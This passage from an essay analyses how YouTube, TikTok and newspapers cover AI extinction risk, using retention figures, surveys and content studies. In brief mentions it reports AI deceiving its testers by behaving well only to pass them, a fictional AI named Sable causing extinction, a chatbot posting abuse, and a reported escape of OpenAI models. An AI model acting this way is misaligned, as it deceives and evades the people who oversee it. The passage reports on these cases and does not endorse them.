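Nine minutes is a long average viewing time, but it is too short to finish either video. Retention here means the share of a video that the average viewer watches. If that average is 29 percent, at most 29 percent of views can have covered the whole AI 2027 video, and the true share is probably well below that, since most people who leave early have watched some of it. Messinger thinks the emotional weight of the ending helped the video succeed, but most people who clicked on the video never reached the ending.

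The retention figure for MechaHitler is also hard to reconcile with its watch hours. The team thought 35 to 40 minutes was a good length for this kind of video. At that length, 35 percent retention would mean an average of at least 12 minutes per view, about a third more than the average calculated from the watch hours.

It is hard to say whether 29 or 35 percent is good. Messinger asked the chatbot Claude, which gave 40 to 50 percent as a solid figure for a long video, but that seemed far too high to her. Two earlier 80,000 Hours explainers, on AI risk and on biological threats, had retention rates of 23 and 35 percent, respectively.

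### Why start with a story?

The team explained its choice in its launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. It wanted a video that people would watch even if they had never heard of the channel and had no reason to trust it. It thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk might depend more on viewers' existing trust. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than a general argument whose assumptions are stated openly. Both can be right, because the team was mostly thinking about what strangers will watch, while the reader was asking what they have good reason to believe.

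Messinger attributes the video's success to many things, including the story, the filming, a strong opening and Floyd's charm. 80,000 Hours also promoted it to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). But the newsletter can't explain most of the audience. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time, which suggests that people who found it through YouTube were keener than the first viewers, many of whom had come from the newsletter.

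The topic probably mattered a great deal. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 also did unusually well, and one by the science YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got about eight times her normal audience. MechaHitler also told a story and had the same presenter and director as the AI 2027 video, with a slightly larger budget, but it drew less than a third of the views. Messinger suspects people were less inclined to share it. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4 percent of the AI 2027 video's traffic and 1.1 percent of MechaHitler's. But 4 percent of 8.9 million views is only about 360,000, and the gap between the two videos was more than six million, so sharing can't explain much of the gap unless it also led YouTube to recommend the AI 2027 video more.

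Recommendations from famous people may not matter much either. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Many new subscribers mentioned him, but Messinger saw no obvious jump in the graph.

The team never made a plain explainer of the same argument with the same crew and budget, so this evidence doesn't prove that a story works better than an explainer. But the story clearly affected some people strongly. One person who had already read AI 2027 commented that the video was more emotional than the written version.

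A story has to pick one future, and each detail makes that future easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told. Viewers can't easily tell which details the danger depends on. Someone who doubts that America and China would race in this way may reject the whole warning, even though a company with no foreign rival could also lose control of its AI. Some commenters objected to the video's treatment of the two countries. Others called it too speculative or alarmist, or said that language models only make predictions and can't become superintelligent. Watching a fictional AI improve doesn't give that last group a reason to think otherwise.

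A frightening story can also put people off. One reader of the announcement felt dread at the thought that nothing could be done, and asked for practical steps in later videos. Another critic showed the video to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

### Reardon's criticism and the third video

Matt Reardon, who has worked as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote a critique of the AI 2027 video. According to Messinger's summary, his main complaint was that the video doesn't make an argument. He thought the MechaHitler video did better.

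His complaint is serious because the team wanted viewers to conclude that superintelligence is plausible, that it may come soon and shape the following decades, and that things are not on track to go well. A detailed story can make superintelligence seem plausible by showing one way it could come about, but it can't show that things are likely to go badly, because the writers could have made up a happier story just as easily. A sceptic who would get off Shapira's Doom Train at an early stop gets a vivid picture of where the argument leads but few reasons to accept it.

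The MechaHitler story has the advantage that it happened, so viewers can look it up. But it is hard to argue from a chatbot that posted abuse to a machine that humanity can't switch off. Grok's failure shows that a company can release a system without knowing how it will behave. The argument for extinction also depends on the system being far more capable than Grok was and resisting correction.

Messinger and Floyd reached a conclusion similar to Reardon's. They felt they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to present at least one complete argument for worrying about loss of control. In March 2026 they released a video based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Yudkowsky and Soares book from which Shapira took his five steps.

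The video still tells a story. The team adapted the book's fictional scenario about an AI called Sable and added research on current systems. Floyd also interviewed Soares for five hours, mainly to understand his whole outlook rather than get a summary of the book. The other interviewees, US congressman Bill Foster, former Trump AI adviser Dean Ball and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had quite different reactions to the book. According to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, the video includes some of the most important criticisms of the book, and Floyd gives his own conclusion. He was more worried after reading the book. The video ends with the point that people have so far managed to live with nuclear weapons on high alert, and a new web page has suggestions for what viewers might do next.

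This answers much of Reardon's complaint, since viewers get reasons as well as events and hear from people who don't accept those reasons. But the team decides which parts of an interview to use, and the guests can't respond to what Floyd says afterwards. One commenter immediately asked when the full five hours with Soares would come out.

Combining a story with an argument also made the video harder to follow. One viewer who admired the production couldn't tell how Sable had held back its competitors, why its virus stopped at 10 percent, or why it went on to cause extinction. Jacob Peacock, who has studied documentaries about factory farming, thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it with one.

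The book has gaps too. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on further assumptions without spelling them out or defending them enough. One is that any plan worth trying is worth trying now. Anyone making a video that follows the book closely has to supply those defences.

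### Animated explainers

Rational Animations, another YouTube channel, uses drawings and a narrator instead of a presenter. Many of its videos adapt an existing essay or parable. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, for example, comes from an essay by Yudkowsky about a machine that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to move her as far away as possible. The building explodes and hurls her body into the air, because his wish left out nearly everything he cared about, including that she should be alive.

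The parable explains one part of the alignment problem, the difficulty of telling a powerful system what you want, without relying on claims about a particular date or company. Viewers can test the idea by trying to write a better wish. They are also unlikely to mistake the story for a forecast, as they might with AI 2027. But the story isn't evidence that real AI systems behave like the machine. Anyone who uses a chatbot will have noticed that it usually understands what people mean, so the parable needs support from experiments on actual models.

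An animated channel also has no face for viewers to get attached to. Messinger attributes much of her channel's success to Floyd, who seems earnest and knows the subject well. Some viewers, though, have guessed that he is AI-generated because he seems too perfect.

Messinger doubts that five-minute videos would do well on YouTube, where she thinks 45-minute ones have a niche. She also points out that a video half as long doesn't take half the effort, because editing gets quicker but the writers still have to find a story and make it work.

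### What fits in a short clip

Apps such as TikTok play short clips one after another, so people see them without choosing them. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the AI safety podcast and video channel The Inside View, began posting on TikTok in June 2025. He posts roughly one clip a day, often an excerpt from someone else's interview.

By September, Trazzi's most viewed clip, of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 1.4 million views. TikTok's figures showed that 15.5 percent of viewers, or about 217,000 people, had watched all of it, and about 11,000 people, just under 1 percent of viewers, followed the account. Trazzi calculates that 5 percent of those who finished the clip followed, assuming that nobody did so without watching to the end.

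On a separate TikTok measure, 18 percent of viewers were still watching at the halfway point and 10 percent at the end, which doesn't quite match the 15.5 percent figure. More than half of those who reached the middle stayed to the end. None of Trazzi's ten most successful clips lasted more than four minutes, so even people who finished one spent less time on it than the average viewer spent on AI 2027. Viewers watch only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts on YouTube, but for a two-hour interview that is still about 14 minutes.

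People who work in the field disagree about whether a clip can get an argument across. An evaluator comparing AI safety channels for donors rated Trazzi's clips at 0.1 for how well they convey an important message, meaning that he valued ten minutes of them as much as one minute of an average Robert Miles video. He thought excerpts from other people's podcasts did not convey a message well. Trazzi put the figure at 0.9, answering that most of his viewing time came from his longer clips and that two to four well-chosen minutes make a point more crisply than the average stretch of a podcast. Another commenter did not believe anything on TikTok could score that high, because most people there scroll idly and soon move on to the next video. Trazzi agreed that his estimate was too high and halved it to 0.45.

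Neither side tested what viewers understood. Finishing a clip shows that a viewer was interested for a few minutes, and following an account mostly means seeing more clips. A few minutes are enough for a claim and a reason for it, but not for Shapira's five steps and the replies to them, since guests on Lex Fridman's show leave out premises even with three hours to talk.

Another problem with excerpts is that whoever cuts the clip decides where the argument stops. An editor could take two persuasive minutes on how rival superintelligences would destroy the world from Shapira's debate at LessOnline, and end the clip just before Marius asks how many people would own a superintelligence. A creator who writes a clip from scratch can avoid this by choosing a point small enough to fit.

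## How does this work differ from traditional journalism?

A newspaper reporter has an editor who can reject a story, and large papers usually have rules on asking people for comment and correcting mistakes. Independent creators can adopt the same habits. For example, AI in Context has its technical advisers approve each video, but it could drop this arrangement at any time.

### Choosing a subject and staying with it

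Shapira has focused Doom Debates on extinction risk since mid-2024, whether or not it was in the news. Some creators let an outside organisation influence what they cover. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced video makers, required participants to devote 60 percent of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society.

Newsrooms have many AI topics to cover, and they usually choose ones other than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported harms or dangers from AI, and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risk, which they defined to include loss of control as well as extinction, came up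 in 7.24 percent of these articles. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception came up in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent.

The 7.24 percent amounts to about 1,180 articles, under 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles that the researchers downloaded. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). These figures are rough because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had found, and in a few categories more than a third of the model's labels differed from the human coders' labels. The sample also ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation.

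Studies of leading newspapers have reached similar conclusions. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three US dailies tended to write cautiously about AI and to emphasise its present uses over speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between 2020 and 2023, which found less hype than critics had assumed, though the papers often treated AI's advance as inevitable. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found more caution in North American coverage than elsewhere, and linked this to a general negativity in North American news.

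News outlets can be as sensational as YouTubers when they do cover extinction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023 that found many sensational headlines. The day after Coxon's post, Axios ran Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, as a news story, although the full headline includes "if the worst fears come true". A week later, Scripps News was more careful with Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

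People who rely on newspapers hear little about extinction for long periods and then a great deal within a week. A specialist show covers it steadily, but its audience may come to think that extinction is most of what there is to say about AI. Newspapers have covered AI risk for longer. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an analysis of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of the technology well before any of these channels existed.

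### Checking, correcting and the law

UN Geneva (2024) announced in November that 62 percent of social media influencers lacked basic fact-checking practices. The figure comes from *Behind the Screens* (2024), a survey of 500 creators in 45 countries and territories that a team at Bowling Green State University carried out for UNESCO.

The survey asked creators what they did before sharing information. The answers were:

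| Answer | Share of creators |
|---|---|
| Check the source of the information | 36.9% |
| Share it if they trust the source or creator | 33.5% |
| Share what they find entertaining or useful, without checking | 15.8% |
| Check news, but nothing else | 13.2% |
| Other | 0.6% |

UNESCO's 62 percent includes creators who check news but nothing else. For videos about AI risk, the more relevant figure is the 50.1 percent of creators who said they checked news before sharing it, which is still a poor result. More than two fifths of the creators judged an online source mainly by its likes and views, and only 17 percent judged it mainly by its evidence.

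The sample has little in common with the people who make videos about AI risk. The survey company Qualtrics recruited it from a paid panel, with quotas for language and gender. About 68 percent of the creators had between 1,000 and 10,000 followers, and only eight people had more than a million. Their most common subjects were fashion, travel, food and beauty. The team didn't ask journalists the same questions, and people may have made their habits sound better than they are. So the survey suggests that many small creators don't check much, but it can't show whether Miles or Floyd checks less than a newspaper reporter.

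Correcting a mistake is harder in video than in text. A newspaper can rewrite an online article and add a note, but YouTube doesn't let creators replace a published video at the same address, so corrections often go in the description or a comment. Ushe Chamboko, a South African current-affairs creator whom UNESCO interviewed, leaves a mistaken post up as an example, labels it fake and tells followers. Shapira admitted on someone else's podcast that his unemployment forecast had failed, so many of his own viewers probably missed the admission.

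Creators can face defamation suits just as newspapers can, but a newspaper normally shares the risk with its reporter and has lawyers who can read a story before it runs. In UNESCO's survey, 32.4 percent of creators said they knew their country's laws on expression, defamation and copyright well, and 11.4 percent thought those laws didn't apply to their posts. A prediction that AI will kill everyone is unlikely to defame anybody. The risk is greater in videos about a particular company's conduct, such as the one on MechaHitler, where 80,000 Hours would probably be legally responsible for what its channel published.

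### One scenario, two videos

The BBC and AI in Context released videos about AI 2027 less than a month apart in the summer of 2025. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) illustrates the story with AI-generated scenes, while in AI in Context's video, Floyd tells it from a studio.

| | BBC World Service | AI in Context |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 minutes | about half an hour |
| Introduces AI 2027 as | "controversial and influential" | "thoroughly researched" |
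| Experts | one critic and one author of the scenario | the lead author and several dissenters |
| Presenter's view of the danger | not given | serious and possibly near |
| What viewers should do | nothing in particular | learn more, look for work on the problem, tell others |

The BBC's narrator keeps a distance from the story, using phrases such as "the paper predicts" and "the researchers imagine" more than a dozen times in under six minutes. Marcus then calls the scenario possible but extremely unlikely to happen soon, though he likes that it makes people think. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the less deadly ending, in which people switch off the most advanced system and go back to a safer one. The narrator ends by saying that Sam Altman's promise of a gentle path to abundance arguably sounds just as much like science fiction.

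BBC World Service gives viewers little help in judging whether Marcus or Larsen is right. It reports the critics' complaint that the paper doesn't explain how the AIs make such large leaps in intelligence, then moves on to driverless cars. Floyd spends several minutes on that question. He describes how each AI in the story speeds up the research that produces its successor, and why this accelerates progress. He also explains that developers train a system on its behavior, so one with the wrong goals might behave well just to pass its tests.

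Floyd is open about his own view. In a transcript of the video, Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, he tells viewers that the forecast made him want to call his family. He also thinks events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as written, and he plays clips of experts who disagree with parts of the story. But he then oversimplifies their disagreement by saying that none of them doubts a wild future is coming and that they differ only over how soon. One expert had just called it a fantasy that alignment succeeds so easily in the happier ending, and another had said the public would refuse to accept either ending. An editor who didn't share Floyd's concern might have noticed that neither objection is about timing.

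The BBC video gives a better idea of how much experts disagree, but viewers learn more from Floyd's about the substance of the disagreement. Length explains part of the difference. The day after the short video, the BBC broadcast a 24-minute BBC News programme, *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2025), in which reporter Joe Tidy examined what appears to be the same paper.

### A newspaper reports on the creators

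*The Washington Post*'s April 2026 report on AI-risk creators, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried, is a good example of what a newsroom does that most creators don't.

The Post described a Frame Fellowship event in Berkeley, but it also approached people who weren't there and might have objected to the story. It reported that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, declined to comment and that Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who has also funded AI safety work, didn't respond, so readers know that both donors had a chance to answer. Hank Green sent a statement about his dealings with ControlAI. For Anthropic, the Post used the company's earlier statement that all AI companies, including Anthropic, need more scrutiny.

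The Post's article includes criticism from people with different concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, worries that many people in AI safety are too friendly with AI companies. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, says the money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. The Post also reported, citing one funder's application form, that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. In contrast, Shapira's reaction episodes criticise people who have had no chance to reply.

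The Post also disclosed its own content partnership with OpenAI, in brackets after quoting an OpenAI executive who had blamed "doomers" for an attack on Altman's home. This was the right place for the disclosure, but the Post didn't explain what the partnership involves or what it is worth.

The article is weakest on expert opinion. The Post states that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but it cites no survey, names none of these experts, and quotes no AI scientist making this argument. The statement matters because it implies that the creators featured in the article disagree with the people who know most about AI.

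### What do experts believe?

The largest relevant survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was higher than the median because a minority gave much higher figures.

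A typical answer of 5 percent is far from the dismissal that the Post's sentence suggests, but it doesn't contradict the Post outright. The question had no deadline, so a researcher could answer 5 percent and still think the danger was decades away. Researchers can also give a probability based on little more than a hunch, so their answers don't necessarily show that they think the risk has scientific support.

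Some articles criticize the survey, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One objection is that asking people for the probability of a named disaster plants the idea in their heads. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the survey with one from University College London that used open-ended questions and found far less concern. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well mention job losses or disinformation first when asked an open question.

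Researchers also differ in how much they know about the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, but it is equally possible that people who are already worried choose to study them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Either way, what "most experts" think depends on whether a skilled engineer who has never read about alignment counts as an expert on extinction risk.

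Newer evidence fits the Post's sentence less well. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, and the Post couldn't have known about either report in April, but it could have used the 2023 survey to write that the typical researcher thought extinction unlikely and still gave it about a one in twenty chance.

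### Shared formats and shared people

Newspapers now publish long interviews like those podcasters made popular. In May 2025, two months before Floyd's video, the *New York Times* columnist Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the paper's podcast Interesting Times. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opens with questions about how fast the AI revolution is really happening and when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational. A listener might not notice any difference from the Dwarkesh Podcast, but the *Times* is responsible for what Douthat publishes.

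News organisations also publish plenty of opinion. In her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Like Shapira, she is frank about her view.

Independent creators and traditional journalists also share people and methods. Sherman was a television reporter before he started For Humanity, and some of the creators UNESCO interviewed are working journalists. AI in Context puts hundreds of hours of staff time into a video, probably more than most news stories get. Creators also depend on newsrooms for material. In UNESCO's survey, 36.9 percent used mainstream news as a source, and Kassy Cho, a British journalist with her own following, called it "a starting point".

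### Should reporters stay neutral?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction against the outcome, which is a good reason for reporters not to take sides. A reporter who has publicly taken a side has something to lose by admitting that the other side has a point. Floyd's summary of his dissenting experts suggests that this can easily affect even a presenter who is trying to be fair. Readers who disagree can also use the same neutral article, whereas a sceptic may never click on a video by someone who is already worried.

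Critics of neutrality reply that it can leave the audience no better informed. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in *The Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) complains that media coverage of the debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". Bode (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that in September 2026 the technology industry persuaded the press to repeat doomsday claims with hardly any basis in reality. Émile Torres (2026), who belonged for ten years to the movement that produced many of these warnings, argues in *The Media Is Failing Us* that journalists interview the movement's leading figures without knowing where their ideas come from.

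Bode and Torres think neutral coverage helps the people who warn of extinction. Those people could make the opposite complaint about the Post, which used the same impersonal tone to suggest that experts dismiss them. Both complaints have some merit, because a reporter who gives no opinion still decides whom to quote and which claims to leave unchallenged.

A reporter can stay neutral about whether AI will kill everyone and still test the reasons people give. Koçak and colleagues found that Fridman's guests disagreed about extinction mainly because they differed on causes and forecasts, and a journalist can question a causal claim without taking sides on values. The BBC could have asked Larsen to answer the critics' complaint about sudden leaps in intelligence, and then asked Marcus to respond to his answer.

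So far, newsrooms have been better at finding out who is behind a message and at giving the people they criticise a chance to reply. They have also kept the risk of extinction in proportion to the harms AI already causes. Specialist creators have been better at explaining the argument. Floyd's video explains why a trained AI might end up with goals its makers never chose, which neither the BBC's eight-minute piece nor the Post's long report does.

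## Who watches and listens, and how much of it is about extinction?

Channels about AI risk compete for a very large audience with creators who cover politics, wars and football transfers. For its 2026 Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. It found that social media and video networks had overtaken television and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most common way to get news. The chapter on creators, Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), reports that 27 percent of people get information from news creators each week.

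The Institute counts anyone who publishes mainly on social and video networks and has some impact on public debate. Joe Rogan qualifies, and some respondents may have had people like Floyd or Shapira in mind. But the 27 percent also includes people who have never watched anything about AI.

### Do creators replace the news?

The vast majority of respondents in Kenya and Nigeria get news from creators each week, compared with a minority in the Netherlands and Japan. The online samples in Africa and India contain too many young, urban English speakers, so the true shares there are probably lower.

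Far fewer people depend on creators for news. A third of Kenyan respondents said creators met all or most of their news needs, compared with 26 percent in Thailand, 23 percent in Peru and 15 percent in both the United States and Hungary. Only 3 percent of Americans got news only from creators. One Man and His Blog (2026), a journalism blog that covered the launch of the findings, gives the same figure for the whole world and adds that creators seem to lead people to use established news brands more. A single survey can't establish that, since people who are keen on news may use more of every source. But the survey does suggest that most people who watch a video about extinction also see some ordinary news coverage of AI.

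The Reuters Institute found that people consider creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional media, but less trustworthy and less impartial. But Americans who get their news only or mostly from creators are three times as likely as the general population to say that creators are more trustworthy than mainstream media. French people aged 18 to 24 also consider creators more trustworthy, as well as more knowledgeable.

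The Institute describes four overlapping types of creator ecosystem, based on whom people name most often:

- In polarised countries such as the United States, Brazil and Poland, people mostly name partisan commentators, many of whom, like Tucker Carlson, used to be on television.
- In Turkey, Hungary and India, the leading creators are critics of governments that control or lean on the press. Peru's creators draw on a wider frustration with elites.
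- In France, the Czech Republic and a few other countries, young explainers are popular. Hugo Travers, who publishes as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28 percent of French people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper *Le Figaro*.
- In much of northern Europe and in Japan, there are few independent news creators, and people often name journalists from established broadcasters. Audiences in Ireland, Canada and Switzerland import their creators, including Rogan.

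AI in Context is most like the French explainers, although Travers keeps a neutral tone and Floyd doesn't hide his concern. In the United States it competes with partisans, but that may not hurt it, because the extinction argument isn't yet identified with either party and Shapira has made his case on both left-wing and right-wing shows. In countries where audiences follow foreign creators, a listener may well have first heard about extinction from Rogan.

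### Younger viewers, older listeners

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the most detailed figures on age. In its *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025), 21 percent of US adults say they regularly get news from influencers, the same share as in 2024. *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025) reports that 32 percent get news from podcasts at least sometimes. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) found that 20 percent regularly get news on TikTok, up from 3 percent in 2020.

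| Age | Influencers, regularly (2025) | TikTok, regularly (2026) | Podcasts, at least sometimes (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 38% | 39% | 39% |
| 30–49 | 23% | 25% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 16% | 11% | 29% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| All adults | 21% | 20% | 32% |

The podcast question sets a lower threshold than the other two, so the age patterns are comparable across the three questions but the totals are not. People over 65 are nearly half as likely as people under 30 to get news from podcasts, but only about a tenth as likely to get it from TikTok. Shows like Doom Debates and the Lex Fridman Podcast use a format that is as popular with people in their forties as with students, while Trazzi's TikTok clips are unlikely to reach older people.

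Men and college graduates are also more likely to get news from podcasts. Coleman reports that 35 percent of men do so, compared with 28 percent of women, and 38 percent of people with a college degree, compared with 27 percent of those who finished their education at high school. According to Pew Research Center, the audience for influencers differs only slightly by education and hardly at all by sex. Black, Hispanic and Asian adults are more likely than white adults to get news from influencers (27 or 28 percent of each group, compared with 17 percent). A campaign that puts all its guests on long podcasts will miss some of the people who are reached by short clips.

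Among people who ever get news from podcasts, 69 percent at least sometimes listen to ones that explain a topic in depth, and 61 percent to ones where hosts or guests give opinions. So the kind of show that covers AI risk has a sizeable potential audience. But Coleman's figures include listeners to news organisations' podcasts, such as Hard Fork, and Pew didn't separate them from listeners to independent shows.

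The podcast audience has also stopped growing for the moment. The share who get news from podcasts rose from 22 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2025 and was still 32 percent in August 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Between 2025 and 2026, the share who get news from social media rose from 53 to 59 percent. The share who get news from TikTok didn't change overall, but it fell from 43 to 39 percent among adults under 30.

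Pew asked people who regularly get news from influencers why they do so. A major reason for 54 percent was that influencers help them understand events, and the same share cited how quickly influencers cover breaking news. Authenticity came next, at 49 percent. Only 37 percent cited entertainment, although people in the Reuters survey rated creators as more entertaining than the news. The Pew answers are encouraging for anyone who makes explainers, though people may prefer to give pollsters a serious reason.

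### Why the polls disagree

The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between a polling centre, the American Press Institute and two journalism schools, found much higher figures than Pew did. According to its 2026 report, *The Evolving News Landscape*, 57 percent of Americans aged 13 and over get news from influencers or independent creators at least sometimes, as do 81 percent of teenagers.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Share |
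|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Online samples in 48 markets | Weekly use of creators with some impact on public debate | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Regular news from people with a large following who often post about news or social issues | 21% |
| Media Insight Project, national issues | Americans aged 13 and over | At least sometimes, from anyone who shares opinions or updates | 44% |
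| Media Insight Project, any of four topics | Americans aged 13 and over | The same, but including local news, entertainment and health | 57% |

The inclusion of teenagers in the Media Insight Project's survey explains very little of the gap with Pew. Fortune (2026) reported that 43 percent of adults get national news from influencers, only one point lower than the share when teenagers are included. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, since the Media Insight Project interviewed 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers and gives a margin of error of 3.9 points.

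Wording explains most of the gap between the two polls. The Media Insight Project asks whether people get news from creators at least "sometimes", while Pew asks whether they do so "regularly". The Media Insight Project also counts people whom the respondent knows personally, and includes posts about fashion, gaming and wellness. A pensioner who occasionally reads a neighbour's posts about the election would count, which may be why 39 percent of people over 65 get national news from influencers in its poll and only 8 percent do in Pew's.

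Even within one poll, the share of people who get news from independent creators depends on the question. The poll found that 57 percent do so at least sometimes. But when the interviewers asked how much confidence people had in various sources, only 28 percent said they didn't get news from independent creators at all, which implies that about 72 percent do at least once in a while.

In the AI risk debate, Pew's narrow definition covers creators with big followings who regularly discuss public affairs. It leaves out small specialist channels and probably Catherine Goetze, whose followers come for tips on using AI. The Media Insight Project's broad definition includes all of them, along with many people who never mention AI.

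### What 25,000 videos were about

Andy Hall wanted to know what ordinary people see about AI when they scroll. For *Memes > Doom*, published in his newsletter Free Systems in June 2026, his team searched YouTube and TikTok for keywords connected with positive or negative feelings about AI. They collected about 25,000 videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in total.

The team transcribed the videos with Whisper, a speech-recognition program. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then picked out the relevant videos and classified each as embracing or opposing AI. In a second, stricter pass, the models rechecked these classifications and gave each a confidence score. They then assigned each video a topic from a fixed list. The team used hand-checked samples to set the minimum confidence score, and counted each video in proportion to its views when measuring the topics.

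Hall calls the two sides adopters and resisters because a video can use AI, as one of AI-generated dancing pandas does, without really arguing for it. Adopting content outweighed resisting content by about three to one. The table shows the topics he lists, which make up 96 percent of the adopting content and 81 percent of the resisting content. The last column is a rough calculation from his figures.

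| Topic | Side | Share of that side | Rough share of both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | Adopting | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | Adopting | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | Adopting | 15% | 11% |
| Education | Adopting | 8% | 6% |
| AI companions | Adopting | 4% | 3% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | Adopting | 1% | under 1% |
| Theft of creative work | Resisting | 22% | 5.5% |
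| Deepfakes and misinformation | Resisting | 19% | 5% |
| Job losses | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
| General dislike of AI | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
| Extinction risk | Resisting | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | Resisting | 6% | 1.5% |

If adopting content outweighs resisting content three to one, resisting content is a quarter of the total, and 8 percent of that quarter is 2 percent of the total. This figure is approximate because Hall rounded the ratio. He also sometimes describes the ratio as a count of videos, so the calculation may combine a count with shares weighted by views.

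By this estimate, memes and effects get about sixteen times as much attention as extinction. Even people who dislike AI mostly do so for reasons other than extinction. Artists and their supporters are the largest and best-organised group of resisters. They use shared hashtags, encourage one another to commission human artists and coordinate requests to take AI content down. Hall found that videos about job losses are often personal and tend to blame a named person, such as Mark Zuckerberg.

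Newspapers seem to devote a similar share of their AI coverage to extinction. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in under 3 percent of the AI articles they downloaded. The comparison is loose, since they counted any article that raised the subject and their sample ended in 2024. Still, the figures don't support the idea that YouTube and TikTok dwell on extinction while the press covers more practical matters.

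The 2 percent could be too high, because the category is fairly broad. Hall's examples include a TikTok warning about misuse if an Anthropic model gets into the wrong hands, and another calling AI "very demonic". Many of the most popular videos show well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, or summarise their views, so here too the argument often comes from the same few people.

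The 2 percent figure may also be too low. A view of a ten-second meme counts as much as a view of a long explainer, so extinction probably has a larger share of viewing time. Hall's sample also left out AI in Context's AI 2027 video, because it came out in 2025. If all two billion views in his collection had gone to videos that took a side, 2 percent would be 40 million, so one or two hits of that size could change the figure considerably. He also published before the reported escape of the OpenAI models in July and Coxon's resignation in September, after which interest in extinction grew quickly.

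### Views and agreement

Two readers of the article questioned what the three-to-one ratio means. One pointed out that Hall had measured the attitude of the people who made the videos, and that views aren't endorsements. Some people watch a video because they hate it, and others scroll past after it has started. A clip with two million views and hundreds of comments calling it "AI slop" still counts as two million views for the adopting side. Since AI makes videos cheap to produce, the ratio may also partly reflect what is profitable to post.

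The other reader doubted that AI-made memes should count as positive at all. Using AI to animate a panda tells you little about what someone thinks of AI in general, since an animator could use it every day and still fear for her job.

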